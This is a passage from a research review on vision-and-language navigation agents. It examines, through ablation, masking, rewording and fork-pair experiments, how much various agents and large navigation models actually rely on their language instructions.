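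After training with the fidelity reward, the instruction's wording had a larger effect on the agent's route, but about the same effect on whether it reached the goal. The experiment therefore supports a narrower claim than that the agent "uses language more".

An agent trained with a goal reward can still depend on the instruction to choose its route. On Room-to-Room, where following the instruction and reaching the goal usually require the same path, removing the instruction lowered the goal-rewarded agent's CLS in unseen buildings from 47.4 to 26.1 and its success rate from 41.1% to 13.0%. With only the last five tokens, about a sixth of the average instruction, its success rate was 22.2%, which recovered about a third of the loss. The fidelity-rewarded agent's success rates were almost the same (40.8% with the full instruction, 14.3% with none and 23.2% with the last five tokens).

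Jain and colleagues take this as a sign that, on Room-to-Room, finding the right place to stop matters more than following the path. The final words certainly contribute more to success than their number would suggest, but two-thirds of the lost success depended on the earlier part of the instruction.

### The control with arbitrary instructions

An agent trained on full instructions could perform worse with an empty one because the input is unfamiliar, rather than because it lacks the information in the words. To check this, Jain and colleagues also gave the agents arbitrary instructions from the validation set and scored them against the original routes. They report that the results were similar to those with no instruction, but give no figures.

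This makes it unlikely that the unusual length of the input caused the drop, but it doesn't show how an agent responds to a different instruction that it could follow. An instruction taken from another route may mention a staircase or a piano that isn't there, so no action would be correct. The scores would fall whether the agent tried to follow the wrong instruction or ignored it.

### Agents trained without words or images

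Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018), in *Shifting the Baseline*, trained versions of Anderson and colleagues' agent without some of its inputs. This measures how well an agent can learn to navigate without instructions, whereas Jain and colleagues measured how much an agent trained with instructions depends on them. Every version still received its own previous action and information about which actions were available. The table shows success on Room-to-Room.

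| Inputs besides previous action | Teacher forcing: seen, unseen | Student forcing: seen, unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Images and instruction | 27.1%, 19.6% | 38.6%, 21.8% |
| Images only | 21.2%, 16.6% | 30.6%, 13.3% |
| Instruction only | 23.0%, 22.1% | 15.4%, 13.9% |
| Neither | 18.5%, 17.1% | 4.1%, 3.2% |

With teacher forcing, the agent without images did better in unseen buildings than the full agent, much as Hu and colleagues later found for one of their panoramic agents. Even the agent with neither input beat the baseline of walking in a random direction (16.3%). Thomason and colleagues explain that the recorded actions follow patterns an agent can memorise, such as moving forward about the usual number of times or not turning left immediately after turning right.

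Such patterns help a student-forced agent much less. With neither input, it succeeded in only 3.2% of unseen episodes. The full student-forced agent did better than any version missing an input. Thomason and colleagues suggest that more exploration may have helped it connect words with images.

Adding the instruction to the images raised the success rate in unseen buildings by 3.0 points under teacher forcing and 8.5 under student forcing. This is some of the most direct evidence that the training method affects how much an agent gains from the instruction. But the gains differ mostly because the student-forced agent did so badly without the instruction. With it, the two agents were only 2.2 points apart. Thomason and colleagues also report the student-forced agents' best validation score from any point in training, which somewhat overstates their performance.

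Success in seen buildings does not necessarily show that an agent uses the instruction. A student-forced agent with no instruction succeeded there 30.6% of the time, nearly four-fifths as often as the full agent, presumably because it had learned where routes in those buildings tend to lead.

### Goal progress in dialogue navigation

A reward can also make an agent deviate from its instruction when the goal lies beyond the route the instruction describes. In *NDH-FULL*, Kim, Li and Bansal (2021) found this in a task based on conversations between a person looking for an object in a building and a partner who knows the way. The partner gives advice over several rounds. The agent receives only the rounds so far, which describe the next stretch of the route, but the task's main score, goal progress, measures how many metres closer the agent gets to the object.

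They trained the same model with two rewards, one for approaching the object and one for approaching the end of the stretch that the instruction describes. The table shows results in unseen buildings. Success means reaching the end of that stretch.

| Reward for approaching | Goal progress | Success | nDTW | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The final object | 5.51 m | 19.8% | 0.253 | 24.6 m |
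| The end of the stretch described | 3.82 m | 37.2% | 0.518 | 10.6 m |

The first agent made more progress towards the object but was much worse at following the advice. The reference paths average only about 7 m, so it was wandering well past the point where the advice ended. It hadn't learned a good route to the object either. The first agent's nDTW against a reference path extended to the object was 0.243, compared with 0.287 for the other agent.

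Unlike this comparison, a second experiment by Kim, Li and Bansal varied whether the agent received the words. They joined the rounds into complete conversations with complete routes and rewarded the agent for nDTW. With the full conversation, the agent had an nDTW of 0.277 and succeeded in 7.7% of the 260 unseen episodes. With images alone, the figures were 0.267 and 6.5%, or three fewer successful episodes. A fidelity reward therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent will make much use of language. However, the task was very hard, with routes averaging 22 m and only 1,145 training conversations, so the agent may have been too weak to benefit from the words under any reward.

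### Hiding particular words

Removing a whole instruction can't show which words mattered. Zhu, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *Diagnosing Vision-and-Language Navigation*, hid either the nouns, which they call object words, or direction words such as "left", "forward" and "stop". As a control, they hid the same number of randomly chosen words. The table shows the relative change in success for unseen buildings.

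| Agent | Dataset | Objects | Control | Directions | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Room-to-Room | −36% | −31% | −23% | −11% |
| Ke and colleagues | Room-to-Room | −38% | −26% | −23% | −12% |
| Recurrent VLN-BERT | Room-to-Room | −21% | −8% | −15% | −4% |
| PREVALENT | Room-to-Room | −20% | −8% | −11% | −3% |
| CLIP-ViL | RxR | −48% | −35% | −39% | −14% |
| HAMT | RxR | −32% | −23% | −28% | −9% |

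Hiding either kind of word lowered every agent's performance more than hiding random words did. Direction words had a larger effect on RxR, where hiding them lowered performance by 19 to 25 percentage points more than the control did, compared with 8 to 12 on Room-to-Room. Zhu, Qi and colleagues suggest that this is because RxR routes often approach the goal indirectly. The same pattern appears in the best-matched comparison, between Tan and colleagues' agent and CLIP-ViL, which differ in design only in their image features. If the explanation is right, the choice of training routes affects how much an agent uses direction words, whatever the training method.

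An agent can rely on a noun without finding the object it names. With the instruction left intact, covering the mentioned objects in the images lowered success by only 2 to 5 percentage points more than covering random objects did. The word "table" might still indicate the kind of room or how far along the route the agent should be.

### Adding an instruction with a known answer

In *Behavioral Analysis of Vision-and-Language Navigation Agents*, Yang, Majumdar and Lee (2023) tested single decisions instead of whole episodes. They shortened RxR routes, moved the agent along each shortened route, and compared the probabilities it gave to its next actions with and without an added sentence such as "Turn left and walk forward". Because the agent arrived by the correct route both times, earlier mistakes couldn't affect the result.

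The main agent tested was HAMT. Adding an instruction to turn left raised its probability of going left by 0.38, and adding one to turn right raised its probability of going right by 0.44. The agent stopped with a probability of 0.72 when the text announced the destination, compared with 0.65 when the text ended there without announcing it. But telling it to walk towards a visible object raised its probability of heading that way by only 0.07, and naming a nearby room brought it only 0.26 m closer to that room on average.

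HAMT's errors with objects resembled those of a simple program biased toward going forward. Yang and colleagues attribute this tendency to the training routes, many of which continue nearly straight ahead at each step.

An agent can also follow only part of a sentence. The supplement to *Behavioral Analysis of Vision-and-Language Navigation Agents* reports that two versions of Tan and colleagues' agent responded to "left", "right" and "forward" but not to "turn around". When told to turn around and go to the right, they tended to go to the right of the direction they were already facing. Removing the word "right" from the instruction would have shown that the agents used it, but would not have revealed this error.

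HAMT's training combined imitation and reinforcement learning, and Yang and colleagues tested only the finished agent. Its strong response to turns and weak response to objects therefore can't be attributed to either method.

### Large models and altered wording

Newer agents built on large models also need an instruction. Jiang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026) found in *NavTrust* that hiding half the words in RxR instructions cut success by 12% for NaVid, 21% for Uni-NaVid and 28% for ETPNav. With every word hidden, all three navigated almost at random.

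Rewriting an instruction in a professional or formal style, however, cut success by 22 to 26% for NaVid, 31 to 36% for Uni-NaVid and 37 to 40% for ETPNav. These rewrites were meant to describe the same route, but they lowered success more than hiding half the words did. A large drop after a change of wording can therefore reflect sensitivity to style, and doesn't show that the model understood the original instruction.

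Research on robot arms shows how a model can learn to ignore instructions entirely. In *LIBERO*, a set of simulated tasks, the scene often reveals the task. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) reports that all the models it tested on these tasks still performed well without any instruction. In *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), a model told to pick up butter picked up the alphabet soup from the original task. Thomason and colleagues' student-forced agent may have benefited from a similar shortcut in seen buildings, where a familiar view can suggest a likely route.

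*VLN-NF* (2026) alters navigation instructions so that they name a plausible object that isn't in the room. The agent must search the room and then report that the object isn't there. An agent that heads for a likely stopping place and assumes it has succeeded will fail.

### Two instructions at the same fork

*NavBind* (Sun, Xing and colleagues, 2026) provides the most precise test of large navigation models. It uses pairs of routes from R2R-CE and RxR-CE that share a stretch and then separate. A program takes the model along one route to the fork and gives it one of two instructions, which begin with the same description of the path so far but then describe different branches. The model has seen and done the same things in both cases, so any difference in what it does next must come from the rest of the instruction.

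In the ring, suppose a side room, F, opens off B. Both instructions would take the agent from A to B, after which one would continue to C and the other to F. Let $L(C \mid F)$ be the average negative log probability of each action needed to reach C when the instruction says F. The effect of the words is then:

$$d_C = L(C \mid F) - L(C \mid C), \qquad d_F = L(F \mid C) - L(F \mid F)$$

Both values are positive if each instruction makes its own branch more probable. If the probability of each action towards C is 0.6 with the instruction for C and 0.3 with the instruction for F, then $d_C = \ln 2$, or about 0.69.

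Sun and colleagues compared the next four actions of four models at 3,252 such forks. The third column shows how often a model produced the same actions for both instructions. The fourth shows the average increase in an action's probability when the instruction called for it, and the last shows the share of forks where both effects were positive.

| Model | Reported RxR-CE success | Same actions | Increase in probability | Both positive |
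|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uni-NaVid | 56.1% | 85.8% | 1.3% | 29.2% |
| StreamVLN | 54.4% | 32.4% | 131% | 80.4% |
| JanusVLN | 51.4% | 30.8% | 44% | 72.9% |
| FutureNav | 54.5% | 25.5% | 55% | 70.6% |

Uni-NaVid had the highest success rate but barely responded to the change of branch. If the two effects were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, both would be positive 25% of the time, which is close to Uni-NaVid's result. StreamVLN and FutureNav had almost the same success rate, but the words affected StreamVLN much more.

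Uni-NaVid's result is puzzling because Jiang and colleagues found that it can't navigate without words. It may use the instruction as a whole to choose a general direction, while relying on images and its recent movements at individual forks. It may respond to the instruction only after the four actions tested. It may also remember some routes, since most of the forks come from the datasets' training routes. StreamVLN predicted the correct actions better with original instructions than with recombined ones, and the gap was larger on training routes than on unseen ones. That is consistent with some memorisation, although joining two instructions can also produce awkward or ambiguous text.

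A model's actions can change even if it hasn't followed the new words. Sun and colleagues also changed the earlier path and its description while keeping the remaining instruction and the correct actions fixed. JanusVLN's actions should have stayed the same, but they changed in 75% of these cases, compared with 69% when the branch in the instruction was changed. Its actions therefore often change for reasons unrelated to the branch it should take, and only the probabilities show that the instruction pushes it in the right direction.

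### Before and after reinforcement fine-tuning

These four models differ in design, training data and training method, so their scores can't show which training method made the instruction matter more. For example, StreamVLN's training includes paths it chose itself, but that is only one of many differences between it and Uni-NaVid.

No published experiment appears to have tested the same large navigation model on altered instructions both before and after reinforcement fine-tuning. The ablations in *VLN-R1* vary the action space, the memory and the reinforcement settings, while those of Ye and colleagues vary the pretraining data, the architecture and the GRPO settings. *SimpleVLN* and Feng and colleagues report that nDTW rises after reinforcement, but they tested with the original instructions, so their results can't show whether reinforcement changes how much the model uses the instruction.

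Every attempt in a GRPO group has the same instruction, so GRPO alone gives no strong reason to expect that a trained agent will use the instruction or ignore it. A model that recognises the building and remembers the route can earn the same reward as one that follows the instruction. Training favours following the instruction only if different instructions lead to different places from similar starting points. CAST, a method that Sun and colleagues describe, creates such cases by pairing alternative instructions with short alternative action sequences.

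A direct test would run one model on the *NavBind* forks before and after reinforcement fine-tuning, using routes from buildings it had not trained in. As a control, a second copy would need the same amount of further imitation training on the same instructions, because extra training alone might change how the model responds to words.
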